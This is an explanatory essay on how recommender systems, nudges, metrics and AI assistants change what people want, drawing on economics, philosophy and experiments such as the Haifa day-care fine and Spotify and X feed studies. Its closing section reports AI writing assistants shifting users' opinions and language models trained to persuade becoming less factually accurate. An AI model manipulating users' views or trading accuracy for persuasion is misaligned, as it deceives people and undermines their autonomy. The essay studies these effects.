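# Manipulation of Preferences by Technology, and How Changed Preferences Should Be Judged

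## Preferences, tastes and the ways they change

Products influence what people want as well as what they do. Shops, schools and broadcasters have long shaped some of the tastes they serve. Newer products that learn from each user's responses, such as video and music recommenders and AI assistants, do this too. Researchers in economics, philosophy, psychology, computer science and law who study preference manipulation ask when such influence is objectionable and how to judge a preference that a product has helped to produce. When a product has changed what its users want, their continued use becomes much weaker evidence that it does them good. This is a practical problem because people usually rely on that evidence.

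In this invented example, the change in a woman's preferences could be many different things. She loves long jazz recordings, with single pieces that last twenty-five minutes, and she joins a music service whose software picks tracks to maximise the time she spends listening. A year later she mostly plays short pop songs, and when a friend asks about it, she sincerely says that she prefers them.

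### Four explanations

She may have learned something. Suppose she values inventive harmony in music and used to believe pop had none. The service played her pop songs full of it, so now she seeks out pop for the same reason she once sought out jazz.

Alternatively, the service may have changed how easy each kind of music is to play. Pop songs are now one tap away, while long jazz recordings take some searching and are interrupted by advertisements. She still likes jazz more and would go back to it if it were as easy to play as before. Her answer to the friend is sincere but incomplete, because she prefers pop only on this service, where jazz takes more time and effort to play.

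Perhaps her taste itself has changed. Twenty-five minutes of saxophone now bores her, even on a quiet evening with no advertisements, and no new belief about jazz or pop explains why.

Or she is yielding to an impulse. Whenever one short song ends, another begins, and letting it play is easier than stopping it. If she thought about the evening afterwards, she would wish she had spent it on a long recording, but she rarely thinks about it. She has noticed that she plays short songs and wrongly concluded that she prefers them.

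Real cases can mix all of these.

### Preferences and tastes

A preference is a ranking of one option over another that a person would act on or affirm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences compare options and belong to a particular person. The listener can like both jazz and pop and still prefer one, and her preference does not make it the better music. People usually act on the ranking they would affirm, but in the impulse story she acts on one ranking and would, on reflection, affirm the other.

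A derived preference follows from a more basic preference together with a belief, so it can change when information changes. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one is the winner. She then wants that ticket because she prefers winning. A taste, or basic preference, does not rest on a further belief about what the option will bring. They call this a "fundamental preference", and one of their examples is a person who simply prefers the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5.

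Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, separates how much a person wants each outcome, its utility, from how likely she thinks it is, its probability. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and failing has −10, and not applying has 0. If she puts her chance of acceptance at 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she prefers to apply. If she then learns that the chance is only 20 per cent, the expected utility becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and she prefers not to apply. Her preference has reversed, although she wants each outcome as much as before.

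Information can change a preference even when that preference is not derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of someone close and loses all liking for company. That liking did not rest on any belief that the letter corrected. The news changed the person directly, as an illness might. So even if the listener's change began with something she learned, one still has to ask whether the new fact gave her a reason to change or merely triggered the change.

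People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, illustrates it with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that want and wishes to be a painter. Similarly, the music listener might really have lost her taste for jazz and regret losing it, so such regret does not prove that the old taste survives.

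A revealed preference is the preference an observer infers from what a person chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, which avoids claims about the mind. On a strict version of that view, several of the listener's four stories become the same, because her preference is just the pattern of her choices. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a preference which merely redescribes behaviour cannot explain it, whereas "she plays it because she prefers it" seems to explain her behaviour. Their objection seems right for the present subject, because a definition of preference should let us ask whether a product has changed its users or only their circumstances.

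### Recommenders, assistants and nudges

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Brown describes the usual sequence on social media. The system removes items that break the platform's rules, narrows what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 that could interest the user, scores each one, and then reorders the list, for instance to keep one creator from filling it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar design at one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the score is a weighted combination of predictions of how long the viewer will watch and whether she will like or share the video. The system makes these predictions from a numerical profile built from her past behaviour. The definition of a recommender system in the European Union's Digital Services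 Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, also covers systems that order search results.

Engagement is measured behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time and replies, that a system uses as its target. In a simplified scoring rule that Brown reprints, a predicted like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and the rule subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait. It includes this subtraction because engagement is a poor measure of what users value. Platforms found this out early. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and one account of the later move to watch time is that it better tracked what viewers found worth finishing. Watch time is also flawed. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) points out that systems optimise such signals because they can be measured, while an item's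 value to the user is hard to measure. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural signals, particularly at high volume, disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions. If so, a system that learns from them will learn a user's impulses more thoroughly than their considered tastes.

To build an AI assistant, developers start with a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, and train it further on human ratings rather than clicks. In a common procedure, people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these judgements to train a second model that can give any new answer a numerical score. This score serves as the reward function, the number the assistant is trained over many rounds to maximise. Ratings look closer to a person's opinion than clicks do, but raters judge an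 answer on the spot, often before anyone could know whether the advice was good, so the training favours whatever appeals to them at that moment.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing any option or making it expensive or difficult to choose. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A music service nudges its users if it opens on a pop playlist but leaves jazz equally easy to reach. If it puts jazz behind four menus, it adds what writers on the subject call friction or "sludge". Defenders of nudging argue that it guides people towards goals they already have. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) doubt that this is its only effect. Preferences shape behaviour, but they argue that behaviour also creates new preferences, so a designer who only meant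 to change what people do may change what they want.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

The service's records show listening time shifting from jazz to pop, which all four explanations predict. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help distinguish between them, as two formal arguments show.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, analyzes the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts, or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who wants only her own money and one who cares equally about both players' shares, each with three possible sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would refuse. Four of the six combinations lead to an offer of exactly half,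 and they include both kinds of proposer, because a selfish proposer who expects lower offers to be refused also offers half.

The other, more general argument is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which describes a person by a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, representing what the person wants, and *p* is a "planner", the more or less rational process that turns wants into actions. An observer sees at most the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which is what the person does in every situation. Any policy can be matched with any *R*, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), which describes a person with exactly opposite wants who pursues the opposite of whatever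 she wants, and this second description is hardly more complex than the first. The listener's records are therefore equally consistent with a woman who loves pop and chooses well and a woman who hates it and chooses as badly as she can.

Nobody would believe the second description, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people choose, which the records do not contain. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational. Under their result, it may still be possible to infer what the listener wants, but not from behaviour and simplicity alone. Distinguishing an impulse from a taste also requires an assumption about how people choose.

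A further complication concerns the line between changed terms and changed tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable, and music was one of their examples. In their model, people want "music appreciation" and produce it from listening time and skill. Skill grows with past listening. As it grows, the same appreciation takes less time to produce, so people consume more of it. On this reading, a year of listening to pop has made the woman better at listening to pop without changing her tastes.

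Strohmaier and Messerli reply that Stigler and Becker's strategy cannot explain every case. Heroin acts on the brain processes that make up a person's preferences, so it would be surprising if it changed no basic preference. To keep tastes fixed, Stigler and Becker also have to posit underlying goods such as "euphoria", and at some point it is simpler to accept that tastes change. The reply succeeds against the claim that tastes never change, but it does not show that the listener's taste has changed. She may instead have become more skilled at listening. The difference affects how one should judge the service, since a more skilled listener is getting more of something she wanted all along.

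### What other evidence can add

The most direct step is to ask the listener what she used to believe about pop and what she believes now. Manski's remedy for the ultimatum game is similar, in that people report what they expect, as probabilities, so that the researcher doesn't have to guess their beliefs from their choices. If the listener names a belief that changed, and she would reverse her choice if the new belief turned out false, the information explanation gains support. But Franklin and colleagues warn that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Some psychologists also hold that people construct many preferences only when asked. The listener's sincere "I prefer pop" was compatible with all four explanations, so the questions have to be more specific than her friend's was.

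One can also restore the old options, putting the long recordings back on the first screen without advertisements, and wait a few weeks. If she returns to jazz, the terms were probably the cause. If she does not, her taste may have changed, but a belief or habit could also be keeping her away. On Stigler and Becker's account, she may also need time to regain her skill at listening to long pieces.

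One variation is to let the listener choose in advance, which helps identify impulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If the listener fills next week's queue with jazz but then skips to pop every evening, impulse becomes the more likely explanation.

None of this shows that the service caused the change, since she is also a year older and may have new friends or a new job. Testing whether it did requires many listeners, with some randomly assigned to a control group whose version of the service does not maximise listening time. The comparison gives the average effect, but not the effect on any one listener.

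*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the film-recommendation site MovieLens. The researchers took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked users about some films in the second group without recommending them, which only drew attention to those films. They left the third group alone. Over six months, with more than a thousand users, attention alone raised viewing somewhat, and recommendation raised it well beyond that. Recommendations also moved users' expectations of a film towards the site's prediction, chiefly where users had been unsure. This is good evidence that recommendations can work by informing people, at least on a non-commercial site with no stake in what they watch. However,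 the researchers measured viewing and beliefs, so they could have missed a change in taste.

### Three separate questions

Suppose we find that the service did change the listener's taste. It doesn't follow that the service manipulated or harmed her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change as such from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and it helps to ask separately whether the preference changed, whether the person was manipulated, and whether the change is for the better.

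Whether someone was manipulated, whether their tastes changed, and whether the change was for the better are separate questions. A good teacher can change a pupil's taste in books without manipulating anyone. A misleading thumbnail can manipulate viewers into clicking without changing their tastes. A person's taste can get worse without anyone intending it, and a parent can trick a child into a lasting, healthy liking for vegetables.

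Philosophers roughly agree that manipulation is a usually objectionable kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they dispute how to define it more precisely. People also have views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which a person starts voluntarily by seeking knowledge or experience, with change that someone else causes deliberately and without permission. The jazz listener might be glad of her new taste and still object to how she acquired it.

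## How markets, workplaces and products form tastes

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how well a market satisfies them. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviews the evidence that markets, firms and schools also help form them. A preference is endogenous when people use it to judge an institution or product that helped form it.

Bowles counts as a preference any lasting trait, including a value or a habit, that helps to explain what a person does. By his test, an institution has changed people's preferences, and not just their behaviour, only if the change also shows up outside the institution. The jazz listener would pass this test if she not only played pop on her music service but also started buying tickets to pop concerts.

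### Five mechanisms

People may choose differently from the same options when the situation looks like a market. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had pairs of people divide $10, both in the ultimatum game and in a version where the other player has to accept. In some sessions chance decided who made the offer. In the most market-like sessions, people earned that role by doing well in a trivia quiz, and the instructions described the division as an exchange. Offers were significantly smaller in these sessions. Bowles thinks the market setting brought out one of several responses that people already had, and does not conclude that it made anyone more selfish. He knew of no evidence that the effect lasts once the setting changes, so by his own test, framing has so far been shown to change only behaviour.

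In psychologists' experiments, people who did something in return for a reward often came to like it less. William Upton looked for a similar effect among 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered money. The offer made people who had given blood before substantially less likely to donate. Among the less motivated, it had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. The past donors may have come to care less about giving, or felt that a paid donation was no longer a gift. Bowles adds that symbolic rewards, close supervision and imposed deadlines have similar effects, so the evidence does not show that the effect is specific to money or markets.

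A form of exchange can also favour some norms over others. In Thailand, wholesale buyers can check the quality of rice on the spot, and they trade impersonally. Buyers of raw rubber cannot judge its quality at the point of sale, so they rely on sellers they trust. In an experimental labour market run by Ernst Fehr and colleagues, "firms" offered more than the lowest possible wage, and "workers" responded with more than the lowest possible effort. Effort fell when the experimenters added monitoring and fines for shirking.

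Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested whether such effects carry over. Groups of five played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. For eight rounds, some groups played under special rules that made contributing the best selfish choice, while others played under the usual rules, which tempt players to contribute nothing. All groups then played seven rounds under the usual rules. Among groups that could talk before each round, those who had started under the special rules contributed less than the others and reported thinking less about fairness. Apparently they had less practice in acting fairly when it went against their own interest. The effect outlasted the rules that caused it, though only within one experiment.

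The evidence on work covers much longer periods. Melvin Kohn and colleagues surveyed employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who made more of their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in their children. Independent men may choose independent jobs, so Kohn's group used repeated surveys to test whether jobs shaped values or values shaped job choice, and found both. Robert Karasek had the advantage of studying Sweden between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. As workers' jobs became more passive or more active, so did their leisure and political activity, a pattern that held in eight of nine subgroups. These results pass Bowles's test better than the framing experiments do, because the changes appeared outside the workplace.

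The last mechanism is cultural transmission, in which people acquire values from parents, teachers and peers. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that a society's livelihood predicted whether it trained children to be compliant or assertive. Markets played little part in most of these societies, so the study is evidence about livelihoods in general. People also copy those around them. Robert Edgerton found that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes.

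Bowles models this with two competing traits, *x* and *y*, where *p* is the share of people who have *x*. People adopt a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. The mix stops changing when

ασ(*p* − *k*)/(1 − α) = *b*<sub>*y*</sub> − *b*<sub>*x*</sub>.

Here α is the weight people give to conformity, σ is the strength of its pull, *k* is the share of people with *x* at which conformity favours neither trait, and *b*<sub>*x*</sub> and *b*<sub>*y*</sub> are the traits' payoffs. If α = 0.5, σ = 1 and *k* = 0.5, then *x* can persist in 80 per cent of the population even though its payoff is 0.3 lower than that of *y*. This balance is stable if, as *x* spreads, its disadvantage grows faster than the pull of conformity. A preference can therefore be very common without being good for the people who have it.

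### Brand preferences that survive a move

Shoppers in different parts of the United States buy different brands. Their preferences may differ, or local shops may stock, price and promote different brands, or both. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, separated the two explanations by studying people who had moved. They combined records of packaged-goods purchases with information about where the shoppers had lived before. A newcomer and a lifelong resident of the same place face the same shelves and prices, so if the newcomer still favours the brands popular where she used to live, something from her past must be affecting her choices.

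The researchers found that past experience affected current purchases and that the resulting preferences were highly persistent. These preferences explained 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares. This figure describes differences between places, not the share of purchases that people make out of old loyalty. Their simulations also suggested that such preferences make it much harder for new brands to enter a market.

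This is stronger evidence than a regional comparison, because current supply cannot explain the difference between neighbours. The movers may have brought with them a liking for a flavour, a habit, or a belief that the familiar brand is better, and the evidence does not show which. It also does not show that advertising was responsible. In older studies that Bowles cites, personal contact was considerably more effective than advertising at getting people to switch brands of products such as food and soap.

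### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and none at the other four. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the researchers removed the fine without explanation.

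The centres' figures give these averages for late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine, roughly doubled on average, and did not fall when the fine ended. Before the fine, lateness at these centres had not differed significantly from lateness at the other four. The sample was small, with ten centres in one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

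In a paper on replicating the study, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the best-known explanation, that the fine turned extra care into a commodity and crowded out parents' own motives for being punctual. Parents who had seen the teacher as generous and had not wanted to exploit her now felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why parents did not change back.

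They also offer an explanation in which the parents' values stay the same. The original contract mentioned no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Once the centre introduced a small fine, they could infer that nothing worse was likely. A parent who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels would then come late more often, and cancelling the fine would not revive his old fear. This explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness, since parents could have been testing how much the centre would tolerate. If it is right, the parents' preference for coming late was a derived preference that changed when their beliefs did.

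Gneezy and Rustichini say their data do not show which of the two explanations is correct. They mention another experiment that gives the norm explanation some support. Participants who were paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than participants who were told nothing about payment for answers.

A later scheme in a French city did not produce the rise in lateness seen in Haifa. The city involved parents in planning its fine and explained the burden lateness placed on staff. It also tied the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept exclusion as a last resort. Explaining the burden on staff may have preserved the norm, but the possibility of exclusion also meant that parents could not treat the fine as the worst penalty, so the French result does not settle the question either.

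### When a metric replaces a value

A product can also influence what people want by giving them a score. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps for their fitness trackers. In value capture, a person whose values are rich or still forming encounters a simplified, often numerical version of them and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. By contrast, someone who counts steps for a few months and stops if she feels no healthier is only using the number as a tool.

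Sometimes the standard a person applies in practice changes while her description of her values stays the same. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding while judging each of her articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and it is hard to detect by asking people what they value.

Nguyen's main case comes from a study of American law-school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to weigh the schools' different missions, but after *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, most applicants chose mainly by rank. Nguyen notes that the schools may only have responded to incentives, because they lost donations and applicants when their rank fell, but he thinks most applicants came to care about rank itself. However, Espeland and Sauder's evidence on applicants came from online discussions,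 where someone who wanted a high rank for its own sake could write much the same things as someone who wanted a good job. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a somewhat better example. Governments became eager to rise in it although a higher position brought no concrete rewards, but they may still have wanted the prestige.

Metrics can help people do what they already value. Many people buy a step counter because they want to exercise and know that they lack willpower. Nguyen accepts that this often works and that people often consent to it. But he objects that institutions favour what they can easily measure and compare across many people, so their metrics are unlikely to fit any one person well. People normally adjust their values as they discover what interests or bores them, and someone who adopts a metric unchanged loses the benefit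 of that adjustment.

In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen concedes that a metric can help someone find a value before distracting them from it. He writes in an excerpt, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, that he would never have discovered the joy of moving well on rock without climbing's difficulty grades, which made him pay attention to his body. Later he became so eager to reach the next grade that he climbed badly, until a friend told him to savour the movement. One could look for capture by seeing what people do when the score goes up but the experience gets worse. A walker who keeps chasing steps although her knees hurt is probably no longer using the step counter for her health.

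### Fixed tastes, changing skills and prices

Stigler and Becker offer a rival account, in which tastes are stable and do not "differ importantly between people". They would therefore look to prices, incomes and skill to explain regional differences as well. This approach has an advantage, because a researcher who can invent a new taste for every change in behaviour can explain anything. But Becker did not always keep to it. Bowles points out that in a 1995 magazine column Becker wrote that the American welfare system "corrupts the values transmitted to children".

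Their approach can explain many of the cases above. A shopper who has moved may know how her old brand behaves in a recipe, so she can use it with less effort than her neighbour can. The day-care parents may have discovered that the penalty for lateness was milder than they had feared. A worker with practice in making decisions may find it easier to organise his own leisure. But skill and price are flexible ideas, and one can usually suggest some hidden skill after the fact. To test the account, researchers need to measure skills, prices and beliefs separately from the choices they are supposed to explain.

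The brand study compares people who face the same prices now, so it counts against an explanation based only on current prices, but not against one based on skill. Researchers could test the skill explanation by comparing movers' attachment to their old brand of table salt with their attachment to an ingredient that takes practice to use. If the two are equally strong, skill is probably not the reason. Researchers could also offer the salts without labels. If the attachment then disappears, it depended on the label, perhaps through a belief about quality, and not on the taste.

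An experiment to test why the fine increased lateness at the Haifa day-care centres would have to hold parents' beliefs about penalties fixed. A group of centres could state in writing, from the start of the year, that repeated lateness will lead to exclusion. Half of them, chosen at random, could then add a small fine while repeating the warning. If the Haifa fine increased lateness by reassuring parents that they faced no worse penalty, the new fine should not increase it. If the Haifa fine led parents to treat lateness as something they could buy, lateness could still rise.

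Skill is a weaker explanation for Kohn's findings about children. Practice at work could make it easier for a father to be independent, but it is less clear why it would make him want his children to be independent. He may have learned from his job that independent people do better, in which case his values have not changed. Researchers could ask him whether he believes this, and whether he would still want his children to be independent if independence gave them no advantage.

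Researchers could test the music listener's case more directly by measuring how well she follows a long jazz solo before and after her year on the service. If she follows it as well as before, and neither her beliefs nor the effort of finding jazz accounts for her boredom, a change of taste is the better explanation.

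## Whether recommender systems and AI assistants change what people want

Recommender systems change what people play, watch and buy during use. Experiments have found that digital systems change people's ratings and some of their political opinions. There is much less evidence that they change tastes. To show a change in taste, researchers have to find a difference that appears outside the product or lasts after people stop using it, and that a new belief does not explain. Most experiments last between a few minutes and a few weeks, and in many of them researchers stop measuring when the treatment ends.

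### Predicted ratings and download counts

Many services show each user a prediction of how much she will like an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether such a number changes how much people say they liked something. In the first of their three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-point scale. Most of them also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. In fact the researchers had set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. An earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the average ratings:

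| When people saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. The gap in the first row is 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. The gap in the last row is not statistically significant, so people were not just copying any number they saw.

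The second row matters most for the question of taste. People who saw the prediction only after the episode had already enjoyed it or been bored by it, yet the prediction changed their ratings about as much. The researchers infer that the prediction influences people as they decide what rating to give. If so, the experiment shows that a system can change how people report their enjoyment, but not that it changed how much they enjoyed the episode.

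The other two experiments used a real recommender. In one, 197 people watched television shows that the system had picked for them, and raising or lowering its prediction by 1.5 points produced a gap of about half a point between the two groups' ratings. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved an average of 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction. People gave all these ratings straight after the show or joke, so the experiments did not test whether the effect lasted.

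According to the abstract of a talk, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, later work by the same group found that recommendations also change how much people will pay. This makes the effect harder to dismiss as a quirk of rating scales. But a buyer who takes a high prediction as evidence of quality would also pay more, without any change in taste.

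The other well-known early experiment is about popularity. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly visitors from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

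Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing download counts, and a song could do much better in one world than in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the popularity figures, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

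These experiments measured downloads, and each person could take part only once. A visitor may have tried a song because others had downloaded it, and then liked it just as much as if she had found it alone. In that case, the download counts would have changed which songs she discovered but not her taste.

### Longer studies of listening

Newer studies have looked for effects that last. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that Spotify ran in 2019 on 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, every user saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. In the treatment group, software chose the podcasts based on each user's music history. The control group saw podcasts popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

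In a two-week experiment on Spotify, personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9 per cent, because more people tried podcasts. The number of people who played podcasts from other parts of the app also rose, by 12.55 per cent, a possible sign of a lasting taste for them. But the recommendations seem to have had little lasting effect. When the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere in the app. Spotify later gave everyone the personalised row, which would have narrowed any remaining gap, but only from late May, several weeks after the experiment.

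A change in behaviour can also persist without a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a randomised experiment with a temporary campaign on a short-video platform. The campaign was part of a content-moderation effort meant to promote the social good, but it made the platform more engaging, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The evidence suggests this was at least partly because the recommender had updated its profile of each viewer based on what they did during the campaign, and then showed them a different mix of videos. Similarly, if the jazz listener keeps playing pop after a pop promotion ends, the reason may be a change in her profile rather than in her taste.

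Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, came closer to measuring taste. They asked Spotify users to pick an unfamiliar genre they were curious about, and gave them playlists from it over six weeks. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. They randomly assigned each person a first playlist of either songs typical of the genre or songs from it that resembled what the person already liked. People who started with typical songs chose a slightly more adventurous playlist next time, but the effect soon faded.

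Over the six weeks, users' most-played tracks on Spotify moved somewhat towards the genre they had chosen. This is some evidence of a changed preference in ordinary listening. However, everyone received playlists, so the study cannot show how far people would have moved without them. Playing the assigned songs could also have pushed them into the most-played list. Unlike the jazz listener, these people had set out to develop a new taste.

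A twelve-week study of 110 listeners, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), measured their attitudes rather than what they played. After four weeks of electronic-music recommendations, the listeners were slightly more open to the genre, but a month later their openness was no longer significantly different from where it had started. An indirect measure of their attitudes also changed slightly, and that change was still visible at the end. Varied recommendations had no clearly different effect from recommendations that were similar to one another.

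This fits with the MovieLens experiment, in which recommendations changed what people expected of a film. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that recommendations also led people to look for more information about the film. A preference formed in this way is a derived preference.

### Political opinions

Political opinion is the best-studied outcome, but it is an imperfect stand-in for taste because it depends heavily on what people believe has happened. A feed can change someone's opinion of a war or a president by changing which facts she sees.

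During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

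Two experiments from 2025 had different results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy, although the exposure was short. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly participants felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

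Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they paid X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

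People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on several current issues than those who stayed with the chronological feed. For example, 40.9 per cent of those who switched held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4 per cent of those who stayed. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile if views on the index follow a bell curve. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their wellbeing.

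People who switched the algorithm off did not change their views significantly. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they switch it off. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

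This explanation could also account for the Meta result, since Meta's users had been on algorithmic feeds before the experiment began. But no group on X went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, so the lasting effect is inferred from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality.

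Even if the explanation is right, the lasting change may be to the list of accounts a person follows. If her feed keeps showing her the same arguments, she will probably keep the same views, and they might shift again if she cleared the list.

The result also comes from an older version of X. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X released an updated prediction model in January 2026. The ranking weights X published that August lowered the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.

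### AI assistants

An assistant can write an argument for one person and answer her objections, or write part of her own text, while a feed can only select from what other people have made.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether an AI writing assistant can change its users' opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentences favouring one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey straight afterwards, though they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written.

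*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 19 language models openly tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

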